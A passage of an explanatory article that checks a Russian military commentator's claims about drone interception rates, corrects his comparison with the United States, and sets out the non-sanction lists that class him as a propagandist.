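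If the ministry's figure of 902 is right and ten drones got through instead of one, the interception rate is still 98.9 per cent. With fifty, it is about 95 per cent. Russia may well have stopped most of the drones that night, but the rate is a poor guide to the damage because a few drones that reach a refinery or a data centre can justify losing hundreds on the way. Sivkov partly acknowledges this when he says that Ukraine sends 900 at a time so that at least one will arrive, and that it sent 1,600 on the day of Russia's parliamentary elections.

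He also chose the night. The Insider had reported on 9 October that drones had attacked two data centres of the internet company Yandex in two days and seriously damaged one of them, in Kaluga. Three days later it reported that replacing the equipment could take months.

The arithmetic in Sivkov's comparison with the United States is wrong. If Russia stops 99.9 per cent of drones and America 50, Russia's rate is twice as high, but Lenta.ru and Sputnik both report him as saying three times. Comparing the shares of drones that get through would make the gap several hundredfold. In the reports of the broadcast, he also names no source for the Iranian figure. The two cases also differ in important ways. A drone bound for Balakovo has to cross more than 700 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, which gives many Russian units a chance to shoot at it, whereas American bases on the Persian Gulf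 are a short flight from Iran.

### The lists of propagandists

OpenSanctions reproduces two lists that class Sivkov as a propagandist. One comes from the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. In 2022 the foundation listed thousands of officials, businessmen and media figures to persuade Western governments to impose sanctions on them. OpenSanctions marks this list as a "non-official source", and the foundation has no power to impose sanctions itself.

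The other is a database of Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention, which lists him under "propagandists, artists, opinion leaders". This entry carries more official weight because the agency is part of the Ukrainian state, but it isn't a sanction. Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council decides on sanctions, and the president brings them into force by decree. In November 2025 the OpenSanctions entry showed no sanction against Sivkov by any government.

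Both listings offer little justification. One entry describes him as a military expert, member of RARAN and columnist for Tsargrad, but cites no particular statement. The information-warfare database labels him a "suspect", but its biography names no offence. His 2026 remarks would be stronger grounds, especially his air-defence claim, which went beyond a government's count of its own successes. No response from him to the listings has been found.
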